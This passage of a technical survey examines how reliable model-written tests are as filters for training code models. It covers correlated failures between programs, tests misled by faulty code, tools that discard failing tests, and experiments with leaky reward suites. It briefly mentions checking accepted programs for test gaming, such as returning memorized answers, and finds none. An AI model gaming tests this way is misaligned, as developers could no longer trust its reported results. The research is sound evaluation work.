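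They also cited a larger NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which likewise rejected independence. The research group included John Kelly, one of the critics. The study is the best evidence that the result did not depend on one class of students or one missile problem, although this account of it comes from one side of the dispute. NASA's Butler and Finelli also concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that the arguments for independence were too weak to treat it as an axiom. In 2005, Cai, Vouk and Michael Lyu, who had been one of the original critics, still called fault correlation a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

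The disagreement was partly about whether N-version programming was useful. The 1986 paper stated that its result did not make the method worthless, only less reliable than calculations that assume independent failures would suggest. Similarly, a filter made from a model's own tests could be useful and still accept many more wrong programs than a developer expects.

Knight and Leveson also argued in the reply that if programmers are prone to a certain error, the people who prepare the test data are probably prone to it too. They supported this with a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the joint failures. But their own experiment had compared programs only with other programs, so the claim about test writers remained a plausible extension of its result.

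### The same missile program, written by coding agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the missile specification to AI agents. The researchers used five agent systems and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

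Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. This is a smaller excess than in 1986, but in 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of this came from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), for example, fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. If a model used the same formula to work out a test's expected output, the test would accept these programs and reject correct ones.

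In a rough comparison of pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the failures matched exactly in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent system and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems. Most of the overlap therefore remained when the agent changed. Changing the agent still had some benefit, since none of the 11 accepted programs by OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any input.

Ron and colleagues next combined the programs into every possible group of three and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which had failed 10,469 times. The remaining failures seem to come almost entirely from the shared geometry mistake. Eighteen programs each failed between 100 and 1,000 times. If all 18 had failed on the same 419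 inputs, every group containing at least two of them would have failed on those inputs too, which would produce the observed average of 131 failures across all groups.

The experiment covers one specification, with one attempt for each combination of model and language, so it can't measure how much a model's repeated attempts have in common. That matters most for self-written tests.

### One model or several

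In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 competition problems in five programming languages with three kinds of prompt. Each model made five attempts at every combination of problem, language and prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then looked at which of the other tests each remaining program failed.

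If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they should share F₁F₂/T failures by chance. For example, a program that fails 4 of 20 tests and one that fails 5 should share one failure on average. The researchers measured how many standard deviations the actual number was above the expected one. The average for ordinary tests was 2.04, and about two thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance.

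Some of this overlap occurs because some tests are harder than others, as in the example of the difficult 1% of inputs. Comparing pairs of programs from the same model with pairs from different models partly corrects for this, since both are run on the same tests. Pairs from the same model scored 0.36 higher on ordinary tests and 0.78 higher on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The score increases with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests, but that difference alone would have raised the gap from 0.36 to only between 0.5 and 0.7. Programs from the same model therefore seem to fail together more than programs from different models do, perhaps especially on the inputs a good test suite needs to include.

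In a simulation, majority voting improved reliability less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Votes among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the gain expected from independent failures, while votes among three programs from at least two models achieved 44%. With five programs, the figures were 24% and 44%.

Programs written with different prompts shared nearly as many failures as those written with the same prompt, even though one of the prompts asked for an unconventional solution. Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs had relied on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

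These findings apply most directly to tests whose expected outputs come from another program written by the same model. A model that reasons out the answer without writing code might make different mistakes, and choosing test inputs is a separate task. The study left out the largest current models, so the 27% may not hold for them.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks, but with a less precise measure. It gave ten coding agents 280 series of 20 successive requests, each series based on a real software project. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed on the same 16% of the series, and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If their results were independent, we would expect less than one series in each group. But agents can fail on the same series in different ways, so this mainly shows that some series are much harder than others.

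### The same wrong answer

A program and a test share an error when they give the same wrong answer for an input, not merely when both are wrong on it. Multiple-choice questions make this distinction easier to study, because researchers can see which wrong answer each model picked.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options per question, models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

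Models could agree on wrong answers more often than by chance without sharing habits, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. The higher agreement between closely related models is better evidence of shared habits. In the larger collection, agreement on wrong answers was about seven percentage points higher for models from the same company and eight points higher for models with the same basic architecture, after accounting for accuracy and other characteristics. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

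Nogueira and colleagues found instead that stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models. The two studies used different tasks, and one compared the wrong answers themselves while the other compared which tests the programs failed. So it is unclear whether a stronger second model would share fewer errors with the first when both write code.

Kim and colleagues also found that using one model's answers to mark another's overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the marker had made the same mistake. Similarly, when a model writes its own tests, a test with a wrong expected output passes a program that makes the same mistake.

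Agreement can be even higher in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model answered correctly. A programming task usually allows many more wrong outputs than a multiple-choice question, so these percentages can't be used as estimates of r for code and tests.

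### Evidence from model-written tests

*"No Free Lunch" when using Large Language Models to Verify Self-Generated Programs* (2024) studied what happens when one model writes both a program and its tests from the same description. It found that models often wrote irrelevant tests with various faults. An irrelevant test will miss a bug no matter who wrote the program, so this finding is about the quality of the tests and isn't evidence that the model's programs and tests made the same mistakes.

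Easy tests could also explain why models' programs did so well on self-written tests in the study by Ma and colleagues. In the calculation for forgotten cases, 92% of programs pass if the suite omits a case 20% of the time and its omissions have a correlation of 0.5 with the programs' omissions. The same share pass if the suite omits the case 60% of the time and there is no correlation.

Ma and colleagues also used principal component analysis to compare the patterns of errors in programs by models and by people. This method reduces many measurements to a few summary dimensions, so that similar items appear close together on a chart. The models' errors clustered tightly, while the human errors were spread widely. This fits the other evidence that models tend to make similar mistakes, but it doesn't show whether their tests miss those mistakes.

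However, Ma and colleagues also found that test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed human-written bugs much more often than they appeared to miss model-written ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models' tests had the same blind spots as models' programs.

They explain this by saying that such tests concentrate on the failures typical of models. On this view, a model that tends to mishandle empty lists might also tend to test for them, which would make it a better tester of its own code. Weak models' bugs may also be easier to catch than those of human competitors. Weak models' wrong programs often fail on almost any input, as GPT-J's did on HumanEval, while a human competitor's rejected submission may fail only on a rare one.

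Bugs that a suite misses are also harder to count in model-written programs. The human programs came with verdicts from competition platforms, but a model's program can pass a weak suite and look correct until someone runs better tests. LeetCode's rejections of programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests show that such hidden bugs were common. LiveCodeBench also takes its expected outputs from reference solutions, so its tests can't share a model's misreading of the problem. The comparison is therefore, at most, evidence against programs and tests overlooking the same cases. It provides little evidence about a model that supplies the expected outputs itself.

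*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (Holloway, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proper comparison. It used property-based tests. A property-based test states a rule that every output must satisfy, rather than the expected output for one input, and a computer checks the rule on many inputs. For a sorting function, the rule might be that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. To write such a test, the model has to understand the task but doesn't have to predict the exact answer.

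Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs for HumanEval and MBPP+. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed the unit tests failed a model-written property test. On MBPP+, 3.6–7.4% of programs also passed a private test suite but still failed a property test. Holloway and colleagues examined the failures by hand and found that 26% exposed real bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. The 2.8–15.3% is therefore not simply the share of accepted programs that were wrong, and any faulty properties would inflate it further.

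The researchers then varied which model wrote the property tests, in a round-robin. They concluded that the failure rates were not caused by models treating their own code differently. This is evidence against a large difference between tests a model writes for its own code and tests another model writes, at least on short exercises.

The round-robin can't rule out errors that all the models share, because changing the tester won't change the result if every model misreads a description in the same way. Even a tester that understood the repeated-character exercise might write a rule that accepts the misreading. For example, if the rule is that the returned character must occur at least twice, both "a" and "b" satisfy it for "abba". Equal failure rates also don't guarantee that the tests catch equally many real bugs, because one model's tests may raise more false alarms than another's.

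### How to isolate shared errors

To measure the effect of shared authorship, researchers could compare test suites by the model that wrote the programs with equally strong suites by a different model. Both models would write the same number of tests per problem, working only from the description. The researchers would need trusted tests to identify the wrong programs. To check that the two models' suites are equally strong, they would also need wrong programs that neither model wrote, such as human submissions.

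Exactly equal strength is hard to achieve, but testing both models' programs with both models' suites can correct for the difference. The table gives invented results for two models, A and B.

| Suite written by | A's wrong programs accepted | B's wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 35% |
| Model B | 25% | 30% |

A's suites accept 40% of A's wrong programs, while B's suites accept 25%. This 15-point gap overstates the effect of shared authorship, because A's suites are also weaker on B's programs, where they accept 35% of the wrong ones and B's own suites accept 30%. On average, self-written suites accept 35% (40% and 30%) and the other model's suites accept 30% (35% and 25%). Each average includes one result from each model's suites and one from each model's programs, so the 5-point difference between them estimates the effect of shared authorship. This assumes that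 differences in test strength add the same number of points for both sets of programs.

An experiment would need about 700 wrong programs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level, if the programs were independent. Programs for the same problem tend to fail together, so the experiment would need more than that, preferably spread over many problems.

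The researchers could also separate misreadings of the problem from forgotten cases. For every wrong program that passed the model's tests, they would keep the valid test inputs but recompute the expected outputs with a reference solution. If the program now fails, at least one of the original expected outputs contained the same mistake. If it still passes, the suite lacked an input that would have exposed the bug.

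Even this comparison would measure only how many more mistakes a model's tests share with its own programs than with another model's. If A and B both calculate the wrong circle for the missile program, each model's tests will accept the other's wrong program as often as its own, and the estimated effect will be zero. Detecting that error requires a third set of test suites, with inputs chosen by people and expected outputs from a trusted reference solution.

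## What changes when the test writer can see the code?

A model that can see the candidate program when it writes tests can choose inputs that the program handles correctly. It can also mistake the program's incorrect output for the right answer and write a test that expects the bug.

Suppose a shop delivers orders of 50 euros or more for free and charges 5 euros for smaller ones. A model writes this program:

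def delivery_fee(total): return 0 if total > 50 else 5

The comparison should be ">=", so the program wrongly charges for an order of exactly 50 euros. A test derived from the description catches this, because the program returns 5:

assert delivery_fee(50) == 0

A model that works out the expected output from the code writes a different test:

assert delivery_fee(50) == 5

The faulty program passes this test and every correct program fails it. For an order of 20 or 80 euros, the code and the description lead to the same expected output. Copying the program's output makes a test wrong only on inputs where the program is wrong, which are the only inputs that can expose the bug.

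*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models can often trace existing code but have more trouble predicting correct outputs from a specification alone. In ordinary software testing, there may be no specification. In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot a function called find_sum that returned a + b + 1. All five tests Copilot wrote expected the wrong sum, such as 4 for the inputs 1 and 2.

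### How far faulty code misleads a model

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared five prompts on 470 problems from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS for which at least one model had written a wrong program. Eleven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote tests for each problem. The table gives the average over the three collections. A test counts as correct if the reference solution passes it, and the last column shows how many of the faulty programs the correct tests caught.

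| In the prompt | Correct tests | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 72% | 69% |
| Description and correct program | 74% | 78% |
| Description and faulty program | 47% | 63% |
| Correct program only | 62% | 64% |
| Faulty program only | 47% | 42% |

The test writer produced almost as many correct tests from the description alone as from the description and a correct program. Adding a faulty program to the description reduced the share of correct tests by 25 percentage points. The share of faulty programs caught fell by only six points, since one correct test with the right input is enough to catch a faulty program.

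In a training loop, the faulty program usually comes from the model that writes the tests. Huang and colleagues found that replacing correct code with faulty code lowered test accuracy by an average of 8.5 points when the model had written the code itself and 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere. The results varied widely, and on HumanEval four of the eleven models wrote more accurate tests from their own faulty code than from their own correct code. The evidence that models are misled less by their own mistakes than by mistakes in other code is therefore not very strong.

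Huang and colleagues also counted how many tests the faulty program passed and treated these as a sign that the program had misled the model. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen object in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* that a faulty program behaves correctly on most inputs, so it will often pass a good test. In their data, the corrected programs also passed 94% of the tests that the faulty ones passed.

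They therefore ran every test on both versions. A test is misguided if it passes the faulty version and fails the fixed one, and effective if it does the reverse. When a model works from faulty code, it writes more misguided tests (the misguidance effect) and fewer effective ones.

The experiment used 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from 17 Java projects. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, wrote one set of tests from the faulty code and another from the fixed code. One method compares two pieces of text and should return true whenever the characters match, even if Java stores them in different kinds of object. The faulty version returned false for "abc" stored in two different ways, and a model given this version wrote a test requiring false.

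With fixed code in the prompt, 8.51% of tests were effective and 0.46% were misguided. When the prompt contained faulty code instead, effective tests fell to 2.98% and misguided tests rose to 3.84%. The percentages are small because few inputs trigger these bugs. The faulty programs in the earlier study probably failed on more inputs, which would explain why they lowered test accuracy much more.

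Models that wrote a higher percentage of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write a higher percentage of misguided tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.72. Models that reasoned before answering produced misguided tests 4.6% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the others. Following the code closely improves a model's tests when the code is correct but makes them worse when it is faulty.

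Zhao and colleagues also used three open models to measure how probable the tests were, with each model scoring only tests written by other companies' models. For DeepSeek-V3, the average probability per token (a word or part of a word) of a misguided test was about 30% when the prompt contained the faulty code and 27% when it contained the fixed code. Over a test of 50 tokens, that difference would make the whole test about 150 times as likely with the faulty code in the prompt.

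How much a misguided test harms a training filter depends on which programs the developer runs it on. If each suite judges only the program it was written for, a misguided test makes little difference, because the wrong program would have passed without it too. The main harm is that the model might have written an effective test instead. If the developer reuses the suite on the model's other attempts at the problem, a single misguided test also rejects every correct program.

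### Replacing the code with a description

Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by having the model describe the code first. The model read the faulty method and wrote a docstring, a short description of what a function is supposed to do. The researchers then used a second prompt to request tests, giving the docstring instead of the method's code. In a more thorough version, the model first looked for mistakes and missing checks, then described how a corrected method would behave.

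The last column of the table considers only misguided and effective tests, and shows what percentage of them were misguided.

| In the prompt | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Misguided share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 56% |
| Faulty code and docstring | 3.80% | 3.17% | 55% |
| Faulty code and instruction to look for bugs | 3.85% | 3.06% | 56% |
| Neither code nor docstring | 1.62% | 2.52% | 39% |
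| Docstring only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 37% |
| Docstring only, after looking for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% | 28% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% | 5% |

Neither a docstring nor an instruction to look for bugs helped much as long as the faulty code stayed in the prompt. Removing the code without a replacement produced fewer misguided tests but also fewer effective ones, because the model had to guess what the method should do. The best results came from looking for bugs while writing the docstring and then hiding the code.

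One faulty method inserted text into a web page without escaping it, that is, without converting special characters so that the browser displays them as text. The simple docstring stated that the text should already be escaped, and the resulting tests included three misguided ones and none that were effective. The more thorough docstring stated that the method should escape the text, which led to five effective tests and no misguided ones.

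A bug can still pass from the code into the docstring. Two people read all 318 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's more thorough docstrings and found that 15% repeated the bug and 62% described the correct behaviour. More than half of the methods with misguided tests had docstrings that repeated the bug. The more thorough docstrings also had a small drawback, as the share of tests that failed on both versions of the code rose from 16% to 18%.

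Training problems usually come with a description that existed before the model wrote any code, so a developer does not need to reconstruct one. The original description cannot contain the program's bug, although a model may still misread it.

### Tools that discard failing tests

Many test generators record a program's existing behaviour on purpose, because they are meant for regression testing, which checks whether a later change breaks something that used to work. *CoverUp* (2024), which describes one such tool, explains that test generators usually assume the source code is correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes the same assumption in EvoSuite and Randoop, two generators that predate language models. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a study of 24 Java projects, found that the expected outputs written by language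 models also mainly reflected what the program did rather than what it should do, although they had more potential to detect faults than EvoSuite's.

A tool designed on the assumption that the program is correct treats any failing test as wrong. Mathews and Nagappan examined two such tools. CoverAgent has a model write tests, runs them and discards any that fail on the current code. It keeps passing tests that increase code coverage and prompts the model to avoid tests like the failed ones. CoverUp shows the model each failure and prompts it to revise the test. For delivery_fee(50) == 0, the easiest revision is to change the 0 to a 5.

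The researchers ran both tools on 287 faulty programs by students in an introductory Python course. They also ran Copilot, which at the time wrote tests without executing them. The table compares the final test suites with reference solutions.

| Tool | Final suites | Suites that passed the faulty program but failed the reference | Discarded tests that the reference passed | Discarded tests that the reference failed |
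|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 287 | 12 (4%) | none discarded | none discarded |
| CoverAgent | 287 | 171 (60%) | 470 | 1,296 |
| CoverUp | 91 | 62 (68%) | 400 | 235 |

Copilot was also given the faulty code, yet 194 of its 287 suites caught the bug, meaning that the faulty program failed them and the reference passed. The other two tools removed every test that failed, so none of their final suites could catch the bug. CoverUp produced no suite for 196 programs. The 60% and 68% are shares of whole suites, not of individual tests, and the reference fails a suite if even one test has a wrong expected output.

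Mathews and Nagappan saw the same thing happen with a bug in SymPy that had lasted more than three years. SymPy's Morse code table gave the digit 1 as four dashes instead of a dot and four dashes. When they ran the two tools on the faulty code, both discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

Discarding failing tests also removes many bad ones, such as the 1,296 that CoverAgent threw out and the reference failed too. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the programs are wrong. Let w be the share of programs that are wrong, q the chance that a test's expected output is right, and t the chance that its input triggers the bug in a wrong program. If every test with a wrong expected output fails, then

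share of failing tests that are right = w·q·t / (w·q·t + 1 − q)

With q = 0.7 and t = 0.3, 12% of failing tests are correct when 20% of programs are wrong. The share rises to 39% when 90% of programs are wrong, as can happen on hard training problems. A rule that makes sense for mature software therefore does much more harm on a model's first attempts.

If the developer removes every test that the candidate program fails, the remaining tests are useless as a training filter because they accept every wrong program. ConVerTest takes a milder version of this risk when it cleans up tests by agreement.

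Code coverage does not reveal that a test expects the wrong value, because delivery_fee(50) == 0 and delivery_fee(50) == 5 run the same code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* points out that evaluations based on passing and coverage reward tests with wrong expectations. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage measured on faulty code is a weak indicator of whether the tests will detect the bug.

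### Aiming at a program's weak points

The comparison in delivery_fee shows that 50 is the input to try. A model that has only the description might think of it too, but in longer programs the likely mistakes are harder to guess.

Prasad and colleagues measured this benefit separately from the harm to expected outputs. They collected 170 wrong programs that passed between 50% and 95% of their tests, so the remaining bugs were fairly subtle. In one condition, a model wrote ordinary tests from the description alone. In another, they also gave it the faulty program and asked for a test that the program would fail. They measured how often the input triggered the bug, how often the expected output was correct, and how often a single test met both conditions.

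They also developed UTGen, a method for training models to do better at both. Given a programming problem with a known solution, a model introduces errors into the solution and then proposes inputs. UTGen keeps the inputs for which the original and altered programs give different outputs. Running the original supplies the expected output, and the model writes an explanation of why that output is right. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches a model to find an input that exposes an error and reason its way to the correct output, which it must later do without a known solution.

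| Model | In the prompt | Input triggers the bug | Correct expected output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Description | 26% | 57% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Description and program | 40% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with UTGen | Description and program | 42% | 58% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Description | 25% | 47% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Description and program | 52% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with UTGen | Description and program | 56% | 59% | 35% |
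| GPT-4o | Description | 24% | 57% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Description and program | 55% | 60% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Description | 24% | 64% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Description and program | 54% | 58% | 33% |

Seeing the code helped the small Qwen model choose better inputs but made its expected outputs less accurate, so the share of useful tests barely changed. Prasad and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, since an input that exposes a subtle bug is often an unusual case whose correct output is hard to work out. The larger models mostly avoided this trade-off. GPT-4o triggered the bug more than twice as often when it could see the program, and it predicted the output slightly more accurately. However, only the prompts with the program asked for a test that would fail, so some of the gain may come from that request rather than from seeing the code.

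UTGen's expected outputs still need to be checked. The researchers had the model predict each output eight times and used the majority answer, discarding the test if there was none. In a trial where the tests guided repairs to faulty programs, Qwen2.5 7B with UTGen fixed 37.5% of them with this vote and 26.2% without it. The vote mattered less for tests written from the description alone, where the figures were 34.8% and 30.8%. This fits the explanation that outputs are harder to predict for inputs that reveal faults.

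The benefit was smaller when the task was to choose among programs, which is closer to filtering. Qwen2.5 7B wrote ten programs per problem, and the one that passed the most generated tests became its answer. On HumanEval+, 85.4% of answers were correct when the model wrote tests from the description, and 85.7% when it could see the programs. On MBPP+, accuracy was 68.8% with tests written from the description and 67.5% when the model could see the programs. With UTGen, accuracy rose to 88.0% on HumanEval+ and 70.1% on MBPP+.

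### Where the expected output comes from

Showing the code to the test writer carries little risk if a trusted program computes the expected outputs. When GPT-4o was shown the faulty program, 55% of its inputs triggered the bug, but only 33% of its tests also had the right expected output. Running a reference solution on the same inputs would have made all 55% useful. CodeHacker attacks existing programs this way.

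The evidence is mixed when the model has to supply the expected output itself. In the Defects4J experiment, telling the model to look for bugs had almost no effect while it could see the faulty code. Prasad and colleagues also showed their models the code, yet GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 produced nearly twice as many useful tests as they did from the description alone. The difference is most likely because their prompts also contained the original description, from which the model can work out the right answer even when the program gets it wrong. The prompts also asked for a failing test, which probably helped by discouraging the model from accepting the program's output. Huang and colleagues included the description but did not ask for a failing test, and the faulty code made the tests worse.

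A developer without a reference solution could let the model read the program when it chooses inputs, then hide the program when it predicts the outputs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) tested the second step by having models rewrite expected outputs from the description. The new tests detected more faults than the old ones, but never more than about 30%, even when the inputs were known to trigger the bugs. Hiding the code stops the model from copying the program's mistake, but the model must still work out the right answer. When GPT-4 wrote HumanEval tests from the description alone in one condition of Huang and colleagues' study, 99% of its incorrect tests had a wrong expected output rather than an invalid input.

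## How much do accepted errors harm the trained model?

Researchers can measure the harm by training copies of one model on the same problems and changing only the tests, or only the correctness of the programs in the training data. In five such experiments from 2025 and 2026, stricter tests or verified data raised the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt by 0.2 to about 3 percentage points. Most of these experiments were too small to distinguish a difference that size from chance.

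### Fine-tuning on correct and wrong programs

He et al. tried rejection sampling with Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. The model attempted each problem five times, and they used the HardTests suites to check each attempt. They kept 4,989 problems with at least one passing and one failing attempt, and built three training sets with one attempt per problem. The first set contained only passing attempts, the second only failing ones, and the third attempts chosen at random. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-4B on each set and tested the copies on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

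| Training data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Verified programs | 36.00% | 60.00% |
| Random mixture | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Wrong programs | 34.00% | 54.92% |

All three fine-tuned copies had a lower pass@1 than the original model. Fine-tuning itself seems to have lowered accuracy, so the fair comparison is among the three copies. The copy trained on verified programs scored 2 points higher than the one trained on wrong programs and 3.25 points higher than the one trained on the random mixture. The mixture copy scored 1.25 points below the wrong-program copy, even though the mixture contained some correct programs, but chance can probably move these scores by a point or more.

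At pass@10 the order is as expected, and the copy trained on verified data solved about five more of the 105 problems than the copy trained on wrong programs. If the copies differed on exactly five problems, and each copy was equally likely to be the one that solved each problem, the same copy would solve all five 1 time in 16. Any further differences that cancelled out would make the evidence even weaker.

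Training only on failed programs did surprisingly little damage, perhaps because each example also included the model's reasoning, and a failed attempt may still consist mostly of sound steps. But in the puzzle experiments by Haluptzok and colleagues, checking the solutions raised the score by almost 17 points. The model trained in those experiments was far weaker, and its data came from a stronger model, so it had more to learn from each correct solution.

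### Reinforcement learning with stricter tests

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own, HardTests. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. They took the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps of each run. On the same 105 problems, pass@1 was 38.48% before training, 36.95% after training with TACO's tests, and 39.42% after training with HardTests. Pass@10 was 57.14% after training with TACO's tests and 64.76% after training with HardTests.

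TACO's tests accept more wrong programs than those in HardTests, but they also reject many more correct ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from accepted errors.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Its system, RobustTests, starts from flawed programs that pass some of a problem's existing tests and fail others. A model writes inputs that break at least one of these programs, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. RobustTests then groups the tests by which programs they reject and takes some from every group, so that the suite doesn't fill up with tests for the same mistake.

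The researchers trained the model on about 3,300 problems with five kinds of test suite, each limited to about 40 tests per problem. The model scored 68.39% on LiveCodeBench when trained with RobustTests, compared with 65.41% with the tests from CodeContests+. Part of that gain came from a different reward, which gave programs a small amount of credit for passing some of the tests. When both suites used the same all-or-nothing reward, the model scored 67.84% with RobustTests and 65.41% with CodeContests+.

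The other three suites led to scores between 65.25% and 66.21%. One consisted of inputs that a model had written directly and led to 65.75%. Another was a re-implementation of HardTests and led to 65.25%, even though He and colleagues had found that directly written inputs let through far more wrong programs than their full suites did. The re-implementation may not match the original, but the result suggests that a more precise filter does not always lead to a better model.

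Rejecting correct programs also harmed the trained model. When Zhang and colleagues left out the validator that removes invalid inputs, the score with the all-or-nothing reward fell from 67.84% to 66.02%, most of the way back to the CodeContests+ result. A manual check found that about 10% of the tests left after validation were still invalid.

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Codeforces problems, first with the CodeContests+ tests and then with the version that includes CodeHacker's successful attacks. They tested the trained models on 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of solved problems.

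| Difficulty | Problems | Before training | CodeContests+ tests | With CodeHacker's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 67 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| Medium | 68 | 43 | 40 | 45 |
| Hard | 152 | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| Total (pass@1) | 287 | 122 | 126 | 134 |
| Total (pass@5) | 287 | 153 | 157 | 163 |

The model trained with CodeHacker's tests, which accept far fewer wrong programs, solved eight more problems at pass@1, a gain of 2.8 percentage points. Training with the weaker tests still increased the total number of problems solved, although the model did worse on medium problems than before training.

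HardTests' lead over TACO at pass@10 was also eight problems. The strength of the evidence from such a lead depends on how many results changed in each direction. If one model solved eight problems that the other missed, and missed none that the other solved, chance would rarely explain the lead, since eight coin tosses all land the same way only 1 time in 128. If it solved 20 that the other missed and missed 12 that the other solved, chance alone would produce a gap of at least eight in either direction about 22% of the time. Training the same model again with a different random seed could shift the results further, and neither experiment reports by how much. All three reinforcement-learning experiments favour stricter tests by 2 to 3 points at pass@1, and together they make a real benefit more likely than any one of them does alone, although in all three the researchers were testing their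 own suites.

### A preregistered comparison

The most careful of the five experiments is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, in which Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and repeated each training run with five random seeds. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO for 400 steps on 250 MBPP problems. The rewards came either from MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, or from the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per problem. Zhang then scored the trained models with extra tests on 292 other problems from MBPP and HumanEval.

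During training, the original tests gave rewards 8.4 percentage points more often than the extra tests did. On the new problems, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained with the original tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Both improved on the untrained model, by 1.6 to 2.9 points depending on the benchmark. Results for two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, also fell within 1.5 points, which Zhang had set beforehand as the largest acceptable loss.

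The filter in this experiment accepted fairly few wrong programs, so the result is limited evidence about worse filters. Zhang puts the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests at 8.8% in one place and about 15% in others. An audit of all 2,821 such programs from the Qwen runs found that only 48% were wrong. The others failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, unstated conventions or time limits. Roughly 4–7% of the rewarded programs were therefore wrong. On hard competition problems, more than half of the programs a filter accepts can be wrong.

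The audit also implies that the extra tests rejected some correct programs during training, which may have hidden part of their benefit. Training improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model by less than 3 points, so a difference between the two kinds of reward would be hard to detect.

Zhang looked for signs that training had taught the models new errors and found none. On 9 of the 11 recurring errors examined, the untrained models' accepted programs gave the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. Zhang also scanned the accepted programs for test gaming, such as returning memorized answers instead of solving the problem, and found no sign of it.

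### Why random errors mostly slow learning

A filter that makes mistakes can still push a model in the right direction. As before, c is the share of sampled programs that are correct, and a and b are the acceptance rates of correct and wrong programs. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·b

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(R(1 − R)). Correct programs then have an average advantage of (a − R)/σ and wrong ones (b − R)/σ. The difference between the two is

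(a − b) / σ

If the tests accept a larger share of correct programs (a) than of wrong ones (b), training favours correct programs on average. With the suite that accepted 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, the reward gap a − b is 0.85. If a and b are equal, the reward contains no information about correctness.

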